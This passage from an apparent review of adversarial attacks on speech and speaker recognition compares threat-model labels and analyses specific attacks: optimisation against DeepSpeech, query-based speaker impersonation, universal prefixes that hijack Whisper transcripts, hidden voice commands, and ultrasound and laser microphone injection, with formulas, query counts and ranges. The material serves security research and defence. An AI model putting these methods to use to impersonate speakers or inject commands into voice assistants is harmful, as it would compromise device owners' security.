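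The evidence for the dissident's version is also thinner. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues put the chance that audio prepared on Google's phone model would fool one of four other systems at between 42% and 87%. They took 1,000 altered words and counted how many had at least as much distortion as the other system had needed on average, without playing the audio to that system. But a system may withstand an above-average distortion of one word and fail on a slight distortion of another. Applied to a single model, the same formula would give the share of words with at least average distortion, perhaps about half, even though all of them fooled that model and the paper reports 100% there. The figures are better read as a ranking of how hard the systems are to fool than as success rates. To find out which of two systems is harder to fool, the paper suggests querying both, which the dissident can't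 do.

One experiment in the paper does fit the no-box label. The researchers removed half of the components from a single phoneme, a window of about 31 milliseconds, without any search, so the attack needs no queries. They then compared the transcripts before and after on a scale where 1 means the same words. The average was 0.36 for Facebook's Wit and 0.78 for Google's ordinary model. The damage therefore varied widely between systems, and an attacker would not know in advance which kind they faced.

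### A private version of a public model

Suppose a hospital downloads Whisper, trains it further on its own doctors' dictation and runs the result on an internal network. An attacker learns from a purchasing document which model the hospital started from, and so knows the architecture and the feature extraction. If the hospital retrained only a few layers, the attacker also knows most of the weights exactly. If it retrained everything, the attacker may still know the weights approximately. But the attacker can't inspect the deployed system or send it any recordings.

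Grey-box seems the natural label, though it groups this attacker with one who knows only how Azure extracts its features. Other labels are also defensible. If the hospital otherwise kept Whisper's default settings, the attack would be white-box under the all-or-nothing rule, which treats knowing the architecture as knowing the weights. By Kamel and colleagues' definition it could be black-box, because the attacker has no gradients from the hospital's model. However, the attacker does have gradients from the public model, which may be nearly as good. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that attack audio can transfer from a public model to its fine-tuned version even where it fails to transfer between separately trained models.

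An experiment on speaker verification shows more clearly how much partial knowledge can matter. In *Adversarial Defense for Automatic Speaker Verification by Cascaded Self-Supervised Learning Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) call the usual division into white-box and black-box "vague and ambiguous" and instead describe two attackers, both of whom know the verification model completely. Here the secret component is a set of networks that clean up the incoming audio before it reaches the model.

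One attacker doesn't know that the cleaning networks exist. Without the networks, this attack raised the equal error rate from 8.87% to 66.02%, and ten of them in a row reduced it to 22.94%. The other attacker knows how the defender trained the networks and trains a substitute with the same settings but a different random seed. Against this attacker, a single cleaning network lowered the rate only from 54.55% to 53.68%, and three still left it at 40.69%. The tests used different numbers of networks, so the gap between 22.94% and 40.69% isn't due to knowledge alone. Both attackers are grey-box by the 2020 scheme, but a defender would want to know which one a paper's results apply to.

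### What to report in place of a label

Suya and colleagues replace the single label with separate entries for query access, the detail of the replies, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data. They also note whether the attacker uses a pretrained model and, if so, how much its training data overlaps with the target's. This is a large improvement, but it would miss whether one model inherits the other's weights, which matters most in the hospital's case. Two models trained separately on the same data would overlap just as much as a model and its fine-tuned version, but only the fine-tuned version inherits weights.

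For speech, a paper could state what the attacker knows about each component, and then list the model used to prepare the audio, its relation to the target and the queries sent to each. Applied to the cases above, the record would look like this:

| | Kenansville with queries | Kenansville under surveillance | The hospital's Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known about the target | It transcribes English | It transcribes phone calls | Architecture, features, original weights |
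| Audio prepared on | The target | Google's phone model | Public Whisper |
| Relation to the target | Same system | Unknown | The target's starting point |
| Queries to the target | Up to 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Queries elsewhere | 0 | Up to 15 | Unlimited, on a private copy |
| Content of each reply | Label | Label, from Google | Everything the model computes |

The count of queries to the target should include those used to choose among finished recordings. When Chen and colleagues tested whether audio made using DeepSpeech would also fool Microsoft's service, they saved 150 versions of each command and submitted the ones that had worked on DeepSpeech. They prepared the audio without querying Microsoft, but could have needed up to 150 queries per command to find a version that worked.

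## Attacks that search for a perturbation

An optimization attack changes a recording slightly, checks whether the system's output has moved closer to the one the attacker wants, and repeats. Abdullah and colleagues call the attack direct if the attacker computes the gradient from the model's weights, which requires a copy of the model, and indirect if the attacker estimates it from the model's outputs, which requires only query access.

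### The 2018 attack on DeepSpeech

Before 2018, the best targeted attack on speech recognition could only reach phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker with full knowledge of DeepSpeech, a recurrent network that uses CTC, could make it transcribe a recording as any phrase at all. They looked for a perturbation δ that solves

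minimise over δ: ‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), while dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

Here x is the original audio, t is the attacker's phrase, and τ limits how loud the perturbation can be. The limit starts high so a solution is easy to find. The attacker then repeatedly lowers it and resumes the search until no quieter solution can be found. Each step uses the gradient of the loss, backpropagated through the network and the feature extraction, to adjust every audio sample at once.

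An attacker needs many small steps to make DeepSpeech output a chosen phrase. One large step along the gradient could make the transcript wrong, but it couldn't produce a chosen phrase because the loss soon stopped falling. In an example that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the loss had to drop below 10 before the chosen phrase appeared. A loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of only about 1 in 22,000, but that was enough because the alternatives were even less likely.

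Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and tried to make each one transcribe as ten randomly chosen wrong phrases, counting an attempt as a success only if the transcription matched the phrase exactly. Every attempt succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 dB. Computing one perturbation took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per perturbation in batches of ten.

### What −31 decibels means

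Their measure compares the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the original:

dB_x(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max |δ|) − 20 · log₁₀(max |x|)

For a perturbation that peaks at 100 on speech that peaks at 10,000, this gives 40 − 80 = −40 dB. A more negative value means a quieter perturbation. On the same speech, −31 dB is a peak of about 280. Ninety-five percent of the results were between −15 dB (a peak of about 1,780) and −45 dB (about 56).

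Most later papers report the signal-to-noise ratio, which has the opposite sign and compares average power. The two measures can differ greatly in size because speech has short peaks and long quiet stretches, while a perturbation may stay near its maximum throughout. Suppose the speech that peaks at 10,000 has a root-mean-square amplitude of 1,000, and the perturbation alternates between 100 and −100. Carlini and Wagner's measure is still −40 dB, but the signal-to-noise ratio is only 20 dB. A paper that reports −31 dB on Carlini and Wagner's measure and one that reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 31 dB may therefore describe perturbations of quite different strength.

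Percentages also need care because they depend on whether they measure power or amplitude. Carlini and Wagner describe their altered audio as over 99.9% similar to the original. This seems to refer to power, since −31 dB is a ratio of 0.08% in power but 2.8% in amplitude.

Harder goals also needed louder perturbations. Each extra character in the chosen phrase raised the level by about 0.1 dB. Making DeepSpeech hear a phrase in classical music required a perturbation at −20 dB on average, and making it output a character in every frame, or 50 a second, required −18 dB. Making it transcribe speech as silence required less than −45 dB, so hiding what someone said was much easier than replacing it.

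### A better loss, and the failure over the air

The CTC loss wastes some of the perturbation. If the attacker wants "open" and the system already writes "opex", the search keeps strengthening the first three letters when only the last one needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage. They kept the alignment that the first stage had found and gave each frame its own loss:

ℓ = max(highest score of any other symbol − score of the wanted symbol, 0)

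This is zero once the wanted symbol has the highest score. The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which contradicts its explanation. The second stage lowered the mean distortion to −38 dB, but the result was guaranteed to work only on a decoder that picks the highest-scoring symbol in each frame. With beam search, the transcript often came closer to the phrase without matching it.

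None of these perturbations still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. Even faint random noise added to the file could undo them. They had to be about 10 dB louder to withstand such noise, and about 15 dB louder to withstand MP3 compression. The attack therefore posed little threat to smart speakers in 2018, but it did show that targeted perturbations exist for arbitrary phrases. Researchers still use it to produce test material, although accurate current systems have mostly abandoned DeepSpeech's design.

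### The same search against a speaker's score

An attack on speaker verification only has to raise one number above a threshold. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, present an attack called FakeBob that uses the loss

f(x + δ) = max(θ − S(x + δ), −κ)

S is the score against the victim's speaker model, θ is the threshold and κ is a safety margin. If the threshold is 0.6 and the attacker's own voice scores 0.35, then with no margin the loss starts at 0.25 and reaches zero when the score reaches 0.6. With a margin of 0.1, the search continues until the score reaches 0.7, so the attack still works if the score later drops a little. FakeBob sets a fixed limit on the change to each sample but doesn't minimise the perturbation within that limit.

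In open-set identification, the victim's score must exceed both the threshold and every other enrolled speaker's score for the attack to succeed. Closed-set identification has no threshold, so the victim's score only has to exceed the other speakers' scores.

An outsider usually doesn't know the threshold. FakeBob estimates it by gradually raising the score of a rejected voice until the system accepts the voice, when its score is at or just above the threshold. On one system with a threshold of 1.45, the estimate was 1.47. An estimate too low would end the search before the attack worked, while one much too high would waste queries.

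### Estimating the gradient from replies

FakeBob also has to find the gradient without seeing the model. It adds a faint random noise to the audio and queries the system, then does the same with the noise reversed. If the loss is 0.24 with the noise and 0.26 with its reverse, moving towards the noise probably helps. A weighted average over m such trials estimates the gradient:

∇f(x) ≈ (1 / mσ) · Σ_j f(x + σu_j) · u_j

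Each u_j is a random noise vector, and σ is a small number that sets its strength. FakeBob makes 50 queries per round, one for each of 25 noise vectors and their negatives. Three seconds of audio contain 48,000 samples, so 25 random directions cover very little of the space. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, the estimate is typically about 89 degrees from the true gradient. A step in that direction still makes some progress, but the attack needs many rounds.

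In the tests on open-source systems, FakeBob succeeded 99% of the time. Against verification, it took an average of 39 rounds (1,950 queries) on one system and 84 rounds (4,200 queries) on another. On the second system, it took 31 rounds to imitate someone of the same gender and 135 to imitate someone of a different gender.

The thresholds on these systems were lenient and accepted 10% to 11% of ordinary impostors, which could have made the attack look stronger than it was. But FakeBob also succeeded in all 100 attempts, averaging no more than 2,500 queries, against Talentedsoft, a commercial system that accepted only 0.15% of ordinary impostors. However, Talentedsoft returned its scores, while Microsoft's Azure returned only a decision and a rough confidence level, so the researchers had to prepare the audio for Azure on a different model.

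The attacker can also use the replies in a genetic search, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations, queries the system with each, combines parts of the best ones and adds random changes. This needs no gradient, so it can work when outputs change in jumps. The attack by Taori and colleagues combines genetic search with gradient estimation. Particle swarm search is a related method in which candidates move towards the best positions found so far. Gradient estimation clearly outperformed it in *Who is Real Bob?*.

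FakeBob, an indirect attack on speaker recognition, had already worked with a few thousand queries, and also through a loudspeaker, when Abdullah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that indirect attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per recording and work only on files. Their table omits FakeBob, and their claim overstated the difficulty for speaker recognition. Their examples were attacks on transcription, which have to steer a whole word or sentence. One of them, a genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, had only worked on single words.

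### Searching among voices instead of waveforms

Much of FakeBob's inefficiency comes from searching over tens of thousands of audio samples, most of which have little to do with who is speaking. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that searches over speaker embeddings instead. The attacker uses a speech generator to turn an embedding into audio, and adjusts the embedding until the target system accepts the result. The attacker needs the system's scores but no recording of the victim.

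An embedding has far fewer dimensions than a waveform. With 500 dimensions, the gradient estimated from the same 25 pairs of queries would be about 77 degrees from the true one, instead of 89. But an ordinary text-to-speech model often produces a voice whose embedding differs from the one it received, so a step that should raise the score may not. Hwang and colleagues retrained such a model to produce speech whose embedding matches the input, and to preserve the similarities and differences between voices.

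They attacked five open-source systems, once at the equal-error threshold and once at a stricter one. The query counts are averages over successful attempts:

| What the attacker searches | Success, equal-error threshold | Queries | Success, stricter threshold | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 100% | 6,300 | 100% | 13,600 |
| Voices of an ordinary generator | 97% | 4,400 | 72.6% | 11,000 |
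| Voices of the retrained generator | 100% | 300 | 100% | 800 |

The ordinary generator reduced the number of queries only slightly and often failed at the stricter threshold, which supports the argument that the retraining matters more than the smaller space. On one of the five systems, removing the part of the training that keeps the relations between voices cut success at the stricter threshold from 100% to 6%.

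A second version of the attack uses no search. The attacker submits 50 prepared recordings and treats each score as an equation for the victim's embedding. For example, if embeddings had two dimensions and voices at (1, 0) and (0, 1) scored 0.6 and 0.8, the victim would be at (0.6, 0.8). Real embeddings have more dimensions than the attacker has scores, so the scores only partly determine the victim's embedding, and the attacker's own model only approximates the target. Still, the generated voice passed 62% to 92% of the time at the equal-error threshold, depending on the system, and 17% to 60% at the stricter threshold.

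These results are not directly comparable with FakeBob's, because the waveform search in the table starts from a random sound and has no limit on the change, while FakeBob has to stay close to a real recording. Hwang and colleagues also list FakeBob at 10,000 queries or more, although the original paper reports averages of 1,950 to 4,200 for verification. The improvement over their own waveform search is still about twentyfold. They did not test any commercial system, because the providers' policies restricted such tests and they did not receive permission.

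The attack is also hard to classify. It is an indirect optimization attack because it estimates gradients from queries. But it has no original recording to perturb, and it sends the system synthetic speech, so it is also a spoofing attack. The 50-query version produces the same kind of audio without optimizing against the target, so the two versions would belong together if attacks were classified by the kind of audio but not if they were classified by technique.

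### One perturbation for any speech

The attacks on DeepSpeech and FakeBob both prepare a perturbation for one particular recording. This is no use against live speech, because the attacker doesn't know what the person is about to say and has no time to search. FakeBob took an average of 38 minutes per recording on one of its targets. A universal perturbation avoids the problem by working on many inputs. The attacker searches for it in advance, using a collection of recordings:

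minimise over δ: average over x of ℓ(f(x + δ), y), while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The sound may fail on some of these recordings as long as the average loss is low. If it works on enough of them, it will probably also work on speech outside the collection. Lan and colleagues point out that the attacker can then add it to any utterance in real time.

Carlini and Wagner did not know whether such perturbations existed for speech. Others had found some by 2019, but these had to cover the whole utterance and line up with it, which is difficult with live speech. AdvPulse, from 2020, used a sound shorter than a second that could start at any moment. Its tests covered only speaker recognition and a vocabulary of ten commands.

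More recent attacks play the perturbation before the speech. Whisper stops transcribing when its decoder produces an end-of-text marker, and one short snippet can trigger that marker too early, whatever the person says. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong, 2025) cites this result but describes most attacks as still tailored to one input. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes a shift towards universal prefixes of this kind.

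*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) presents the most versatile example so far, a prefix that lasts about a second and resembles an everyday sound such as a notification tone or a car horn. The attacker can train it to add chosen words before the real transcript, replace the transcript with chosen text, or garble it. On 13 open models, adding words worked 97.6% of the time when the audio was fed in as a file and 91.5% when it was played through a loudspeaker. Replacing the transcript worked 93.4% and 89.5% of the time, respectively. Garbling raised the word error rate to 118%.

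Liu and colleagues call the attack "synchronization-free". The prefix doesn't have to line up with any particular word, but it must come at the start of the audio the system processes. An attacker in the room must therefore play it before the person speaks, or play it repeatedly and hope that one repetition falls in the right place.

A prefix doesn't fit the usual definitions well, because it adds sound before the speech and leaves the speech itself unchanged. We can treat it as a perturbation if we assume the original recording starts with a second of silence, to which the attacker adds the sound. But the signal-to-noise ratio is then a poor guide to whether anyone would notice the sound, because no speech covers it. Prefixes are also hard to classify by input granularity, because the attacker can replace the entire transcript without altering any phoneme, word or sentence.

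### Do attacks on one task carry over to the other?

Abdullah and colleagues claimed in 2020 that an attack on speech recognition generally works "wholesale" on speaker recognition, because the two kinds of system share most of their stages. They applied this claim to both optimization and signal-processing attacks, but their two examples were signal-processing attacks. However, their table lists eleven optimization attacks on speech recognition, none of which had been tested on speaker recognition. It marks seven of them, including Carlini and Wagner's, as unlikely to work there and two as uncertain.

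*Who is Real Bob?* had already given a reason to doubt that the same altered recording would fool both speech and speaker recognition systems. Speech recognition is designed to ignore who is speaking, and speaker recognition is designed to ignore the words, so a change that affects one may not affect the other. Attackers can still use gradient-based searches on both tasks by changing the loss.

Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, using white-box attacks on DeepSpeech, following Carlini and Wagner. They took a recording from each of 109 speakers and tried to make DeepSpeech transcribe it as each of 16 phrases, from "yes" to long sentences full of rare letters. They then checked whether two speaker recognition models still matched the altered recordings to the right people, at a threshold that lets through 0.1%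 of impostors.

For "yes" and "open the door", both models matched every speaker. For "call emergency services", they matched 97% and 98% of speakers. They did worst on a 19-word sentence about a wizard and a frog, for which one model matched 44% and the other 72%. Attacks on transcription can therefore disturb speaker recognition, to a degree that depends on the phrase.

Dar and colleagues attribute part of the effect to phonetics, and report that phrases with many sounds such as "s", "sh" and "j" did more damage. However, the longer phrases also needed louder perturbations, and the signal-to-noise ratio fell from about 40 dB to about 15 dB across the tests. The study did not compare these perturbations with ordinary noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the sounds in the phrase and how much from the noise.

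The study also shows concealment rather than impersonation, because the altered recordings became harder to match to their real speakers but weren't shown to match anyone the attacker might have chosen. Altering short commands didn't affect how well they matched their speakers, which could help an attacker. If a door lock checks both the words and the voice, a recording of the owner saying something harmless could be altered so that the lock transcribes it as "open the door" and still matches it to the owner.

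Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, tested whether universal perturbations made for speaker recognition also work against speech recognition, and vice versa. Two perturbations made for speaker recognition garbled at most 7.3% of transcripts on any of five speech recognition systems. In the other direction, a perturbation made for speech recognition never made any of six speaker models identify the target speaker. A second one did so at most 3.4% of the time on five of the models, but 58.6% of the time on the sixth. This second test is demanding because the model had to pick one particular speaker out of 81, and the perturbations weren't designed to target any speaker.

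Sun and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two tasks and found them almost at right angles, so a small step that helps an attack on one task should have little effect on the other. They conclude that the two goals don't conflict, and that one perturbation can achieve both if the attacker pursues them in the same search. Their combined perturbation garbled 60% to 100% of transcripts, depending on the system, and made all six speaker models identify the speaker as the chosen person at least 99.9% of the time.

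The perturbation was very loud, though. The signal-to-noise ratio was −7 dB, so the perturbation had about five times the power of the speech. The recording scored 1.63 on an automatic quality measure that runs from 1 to 5. A listener would certainly hear the perturbation and might well struggle to understand the words, although Sun and colleagues call it imperceptible. By the usual definition, a recording is an adversarial example for speech recognition only if a person can still understand it.

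## Attacks on signal processing and on the microphone

An optimization attack adjusts audio until a particular network makes a mistake. An attacker can also exploit the stages before the network, such as the microphone and the fixed formulas that turn sound into features. These stages vary less between systems than the networks do, so an attack on them can work on several systems with little adjustment.

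### Why different sounds have nearly the same features

The Fourier transform represents each frequency in a frame of audio by a complex number a + bi. The magnitude √(a² + b²) is the strength of that frequency, and the angle is its phase, or where in its cycle the wave starts. The usual features keep the magnitude and discard the phase. The numbers 5, 3 + 4i and −4 + 3i all have a magnitude of 5, so a system that uses only magnitudes can't tell them apart.

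Playing a frame backwards also leaves the magnitudes unchanged. For example, frames with the samples 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1 both have magnitudes of 10, 2.8, 2 and 2.8. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact in one of its four ways of altering a command. Reversing a recording in short pieces creates jumps where the pieces meet, which people hear as noise. The features are similar but not identical to those of the original, because speech systems use overlapping frames and many frames straddle two pieces.

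Scrambling the phase of speech separately in every frame breaks up the wave and can make the speech hard to follow. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' observation that people are not very sensitive to phase, but scrambling is different from shifting the phase of a steady tone.

Whisper's features also omit phase. Thirty seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second contain 480,000 samples, which Whisper reduces to 240,000 numbers with 80 frequency bands or 384,000 with 128. Some different sounds must therefore still produce the same features, although Whisper leaves less room for this than the classic method, which keeps only a few numbers per frame.

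### Noise to people, commands to machines

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) turned this loss of information into an attack. The title is a phrase that Google's assistant often mistook for its wake phrase, "OK Google". The researchers reduced a spoken command to features with barely enough detail for Google's speech service to recognise it, then converted these back into sound. The features don't fully determine the sound, so the conversion adds noise. People can hear the result, but the attacker hopes they will ignore it. For example, an attacker might play the noise through a lift's loudspeaker to the phone in a passenger's pocket.

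Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, repeated the attack on an Android phone and an iPhone, both using Google's speech recognition. They played each command from about three metres away, 15 dB louder than the background noise, and paid listeners to transcribe recordings. The table gives the share of correct results:

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, obfuscated | Listeners, normal | Listeners, obfuscated |
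|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Of the obfuscated phrases, only "OK Google" was both reliably recognised by the phones and hard for people to understand. Obfuscating "call 911" made it harder for the phones to recognise and, if anything, easier for people to understand. The attack's average success rate on the phones, 60%, hides this difference between phrases. An attacker also needs the phone to recognise the wake phrase and then a command. If the two succeed independently, "OK Google" followed by "turn on airplane mode" would work about 43% of the time.

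The listeners could replay the recordings and earned a bonus for correct answers, so a passer-by would probably understand less. But the attacker has to be close, because the phones stopped recognising speech from more than 3.5 metres away.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked an open-source system whose workings they knew in full. Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) reports that no listener understood even half the words in the commands used in this attack. Nextgov's journalists also played the commands made for Google from YouTube on laptops. The command "What is my current location" produced transcripts ranging from "rate my current location" to "Frank Ocean".

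Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues tested their 2019 attack on twelve speech and speaker recognition models, seven of them proprietary, and treated all twelve as black boxes. They generated over 20,000 noisy recordings, with each attack taking seconds, and report successful attacks on every model. This does not show what share of the recordings worked. They assumed the loudspeaker was only about 30 centimetres from the target, which might be realistic if the attacker has hijacked another smart device nearby.

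One attack on speaker recognition starts from a recording of the victim that the system already accepts and makes it unintelligible to people. This is a disguised replay attack, because the system correctly matches the voice to the victim. Hidden commands are also the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, because the model transcribes the command correctly but a human listener can't understand it.

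The method keeps the features close to those of the original command, so an attacker can use it to hide a command but not to make ordinary-sounding speech transcribe as something else. In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues found no signal-processing attack that sounded clean and produced a chosen transcript.

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues argue that a more robust network would not help much, because it receives virtually the same features with or without an attack. This argument is convincing for networks that use fixed features, but less so for those that learn their own features from the waveform, which still contains the phase. The success rates were measured on phones and services from 2015 to 2019, so they don't show how often such an attack would work on Whisper.

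### Removing what people hardly hear

Hidden commands make speech unintelligible to people without changing the transcript. The Kenansville attack instead changes the transcript while leaving the speech intelligible. Its name comes from an altered recording of "no evil", which a model transcribed as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

The attack discards a recording's faintest components. If a sound has five frequencies with amplitudes of 100, 60, 8, 3 and 1, discarding the last two removes only 0.07% of the energy, and the louder frequencies may mask them. But speech features use the logarithm of the energy, so a faint band can matter as much as a loud one. Cutting a band's energy from 1 to 0.01 shifts its logarithm by the same amount as cutting it from 10,000 to 100.

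This probably explains part of the effect. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, who designed the attack, think it works because the networks have learned to rely on faint components that people ignore. When they compared how DeepSpeech 2 processed original and altered recordings, the differences were largest in the early layers and shrank in later ones, but were still large enough to change the transcript. Adding white noise alone to the speech did not work as an attack.

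The researchers tested two versions of the attack, one that splits the audio into fixed frequencies and one that derives the components from the recording itself. On a set of 1,000 common English words, with a limit of 15 queries per word, both eventually caused errors at least 85% of the time on each of five speech recognition systems. The audio stayed below a distortion limit based on an old mobile phone codec, and the researchers treated this limit as the point where speech becomes incomprehensible. The 85% figure may not hold for whole sentences, because isolated words give a system no context for correcting errors.

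In sentences, the fixed-frequency version worked best on vowels. The researchers also attacked Microsoft's Azure speaker identification service, which they had trained on 20 people. They estimate that altering one phoneme in 33, or about one every eight words, would make misidentification likely.

The distortion-based estimates of how well the audio transfers to other models depend heavily on which model it was prepared on. Audio prepared on DeepSpeech has an estimated 3% to 31% chance of fooling another system, compared with 42% to 87% for audio prepared on Google's phone model. The gap is mostly because DeepSpeech was the easiest of the five models to fool and Google's phone model was the hardest.

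To test intelligibility, the researchers had 61 people transcribe a phone conversation of about a minute, parts of which had been altered. Accuracy was 90% on the altered parts and 98% on the others. The paper calls this difference not significant, but only because it used a threshold of 0.01. The p-value was 0.024, which is significant at the more usual threshold of 0.05. A caller trying to evade surveillance could probably accept this loss of accuracy. The study supports the claim that people can follow altered speech, but it did not test whether they notice the alteration.

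For the telephone test, the researchers took recordings that had already fooled the systems, sent them over a mobile network to an iPhone, and then submitted the received audio. The fixed-frequency version survived better overall, though it often lost its effect on DeepSpeech and Facebook's Wit. Some of the remaining errors may come from the call itself, since a phone network also degrades ordinary speech.

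The 2020 survey classes both Kenansville and the hidden commands of 2019 as signal-processing attacks. It argues that training a network on audio from these attacks may not help, because altered and ordinary recordings have similar features. That reasoning applies to the hidden commands but not to Kenansville, which changes the transcript and normally could not do so if the features stayed nearly the same.

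### Speech carried on ultrasound

A microphone attack gets a command into the system without playing audible speech. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) does this with ultrasound, which lies above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing. The attack varies the amplitude of an ultrasonic tone with the speech signal m, so the microphone receives s = (1 + m) · cos(2πft), where f is the frequency of the tone and t is time.

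An ideal microphone would only scale this signal, and the low-pass filter behind it would remove everything. The output of a real microphone also contains a small term proportional to s²:

s² = (1 + m)² · cos²(2πft) = ½ + m + ½m² + terms near 2f

The filter removes the terms near 2f, but the speech m passes through at its original frequencies. The constant ½ carries no sound, and the distortion ½m² is small when m is small. If m is 0.1, the distortion is 0.005.

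The 2020 survey instead describes the ultrasound as "aliased down" below 20 kHz during recording. Aliasing is a different effect, which occurs when a converter takes too few samples to follow a wave. At 44,100 samples a second, a 30 kHz tone produces the same samples as a 14.1 kHz tone. If aliasing were responsible, a 2 kHz whistle carried on a 30 kHz tone would appear at 12.1 and 16.1 kHz, and speech shifted this way would be useless as a command. Zhang and colleagues sent a 2 kHz whistle on a 20 kHz tone and found it at 2 kHz in the microphone's output, before any filtering or sampling.

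A filter in front of the converter prevents aliasing, but it can't stop DolphinAttack, because the command is already at speech frequencies when it reaches the filter. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues therefore seem to be wrong when they write that a system can easily filter out the attack. The 2020 survey, which has the same lead author, is right that software can't filter it out in this way, although the recovered speech may contain traces that a detector could use.

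Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems. The maximum distance at which a command worked varied widely. For Siri, it was 175 centimetres on an iPhone 4s but only 4 on an iPhone 6s. On a single iPhone SE, it was 30 centimetres for Siri and 16 for Google's Chrome browser. The hardware therefore seems to matter more than the recognition software, though the iPhone 4s and 6s also ran different versions of iOS.

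*Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) describes a similar attack that worked every time on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. An attacker can't extend the range just by turning up the volume, because the loudspeaker's response also has a squared term, which makes the command audible at high power.

Sending a command by ultrasound also doesn't help it pass a check on the speaker's voice. Siri accepted its wake phrase only from a voice like the owner's, so Zhang and colleagues trained it on one synthetic voice and tried the phrase in 89 others. Siri responded to 35 of them. Once active, it accepted commands in all 89 voices.

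### Commands sent by light

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) sent commands with a laser. They varied the laser's brightness in step with the sound wave of a spoken command, and the microphone produced an electrical signal of the same shape, as if it had picked up the sound.

Light probably moves the microphone's diaphragm, the thin membrane that normally vibrates with sound. This is the photoacoustic effect, in which a material absorbs light and vibrates. Light also creates a current directly in the chip that turns the diaphragm's movement into a voltage. To separate the two effects, the researchers opened a microphone and aimed the laser at one part at a time. The signal was strongest when the laser hit the chip. It disappeared when they covered the chip with opaque resin, but light on the diaphragm still produced a signal. They infer that the diaphragm moves,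 since it is a simple capacitor with no circuitry of its own. In an attack from outside the microphone, both effects probably contribute.

A distance counted as successful only if the device recognised each of four commands three times in a row. With a laser no stronger than a legal pointer, the attack succeeded on a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus at 110 metres, the full length of the corridor. Phones were much harder to attack. Even with a laser twelve times as powerful, the range was 10 metres for an iPhone XR and 5 metres for a Samsung Galaxy S9 and a Google Pixel 2.

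The phones also checked the speaker's voice. The researchers had enrolled the voice they used for the commands, so the phone results apply to an attacker who already has a suitable voice. The smart speakers accepted any voice by default.

Light has to reach the microphone's opening, so the attacker needs a clear view of the device, though the light can pass through a closed window. Many devices also show a light when they accept a command, so the attacker can use each attempt as a query and see whether it worked, even though the device sends the attacker no data.

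### "Miscellaneous" or "sensor"

The 2020 survey divides attacks into optimization attacks, signal-processing attacks and a miscellaneous remainder. Chen and colleagues name the component that each attack exploits:

| Attack | What people hear | Class in the 2020 survey | Class in Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cocaine Noodles* | Noise | Miscellaneous | Pre-processing |
| *Hidden Voice Commands*, on phones | Mostly noise | Miscellaneous | Pre-processing |
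| *Hidden Voice Commands*, white-box | Noise | Direct optimization | Acoustic model |
| Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues | Noise | Signal processing | Pre-processing |
| Kenansville | Intelligible speech | Signal processing | Pre-processing |
| *DolphinAttack* | Nothing | Miscellaneous | Sensor |
| *Light Commands* | Nothing | Miscellaneous | Sensor |

The survey's "miscellaneous" category doesn't show which component needs repair. It groups *Cocaine Noodles*, which exploits feature extraction, with two attacks on the microphone, and separates it from the 2019 attack, which exploits much the same weakness. The survey also applies its categories inconsistently. Its discussion of defences cites *DolphinAttack* as a signal-processing attack whose perturbation disappears during feature extraction, but the ultrasound is gone before that stage, and the features are computed from the recovered command.

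Chen and colleagues' sensor class helps a manufacturer know where to look, but it covers quite different weaknesses. It includes attacks that use ultrasound, attacks that use light, and attacks that use a headphone cable as an antenna. An opaque cover over the microphone's chip would weaken a laser attack but not the other two kinds. Their pre-processing class has a similar problem, because it combines hidden commands, which machines recognise but people struggle to understand, with Kenansville, which makes machines mistranscribe speech that people can still understand.

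Describing an attack by the sensor it targets can also hide the effect of the recognition software. Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser at the same microphone on a Facebook Portal Mini to test two assistants. Facebook's assistant needed six times as much laser power as Amazon's Alexa and never recognised the word "laser". The researchers attribute the difference to the software.

Both surveys call the microphone attacks black-box, which is accurate only for the recognition software. Zhang et al. and Sugawara et al. both assume the attacker has studied a device of the same model as the target. The 2020 survey's five categories of attacker knowledge cover the task and the stages from preprocessing onwards, but not the microphone.

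*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks on robots and other physical systems by the attacker's knowledge and by whether the attack is digital or physical. Its list of audio attacks includes *Cocaine Noodles* and two later attacks, one from 2019 and one from 2023 that sends commands through physical barriers, but omits *DolphinAttack* and *Light Commands*. It lists *Hidden Voice Commands* only as a white-box attack and leaves out the black-box version, which worked on ordinary phones.

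## How the audio reaches the system and what people hear

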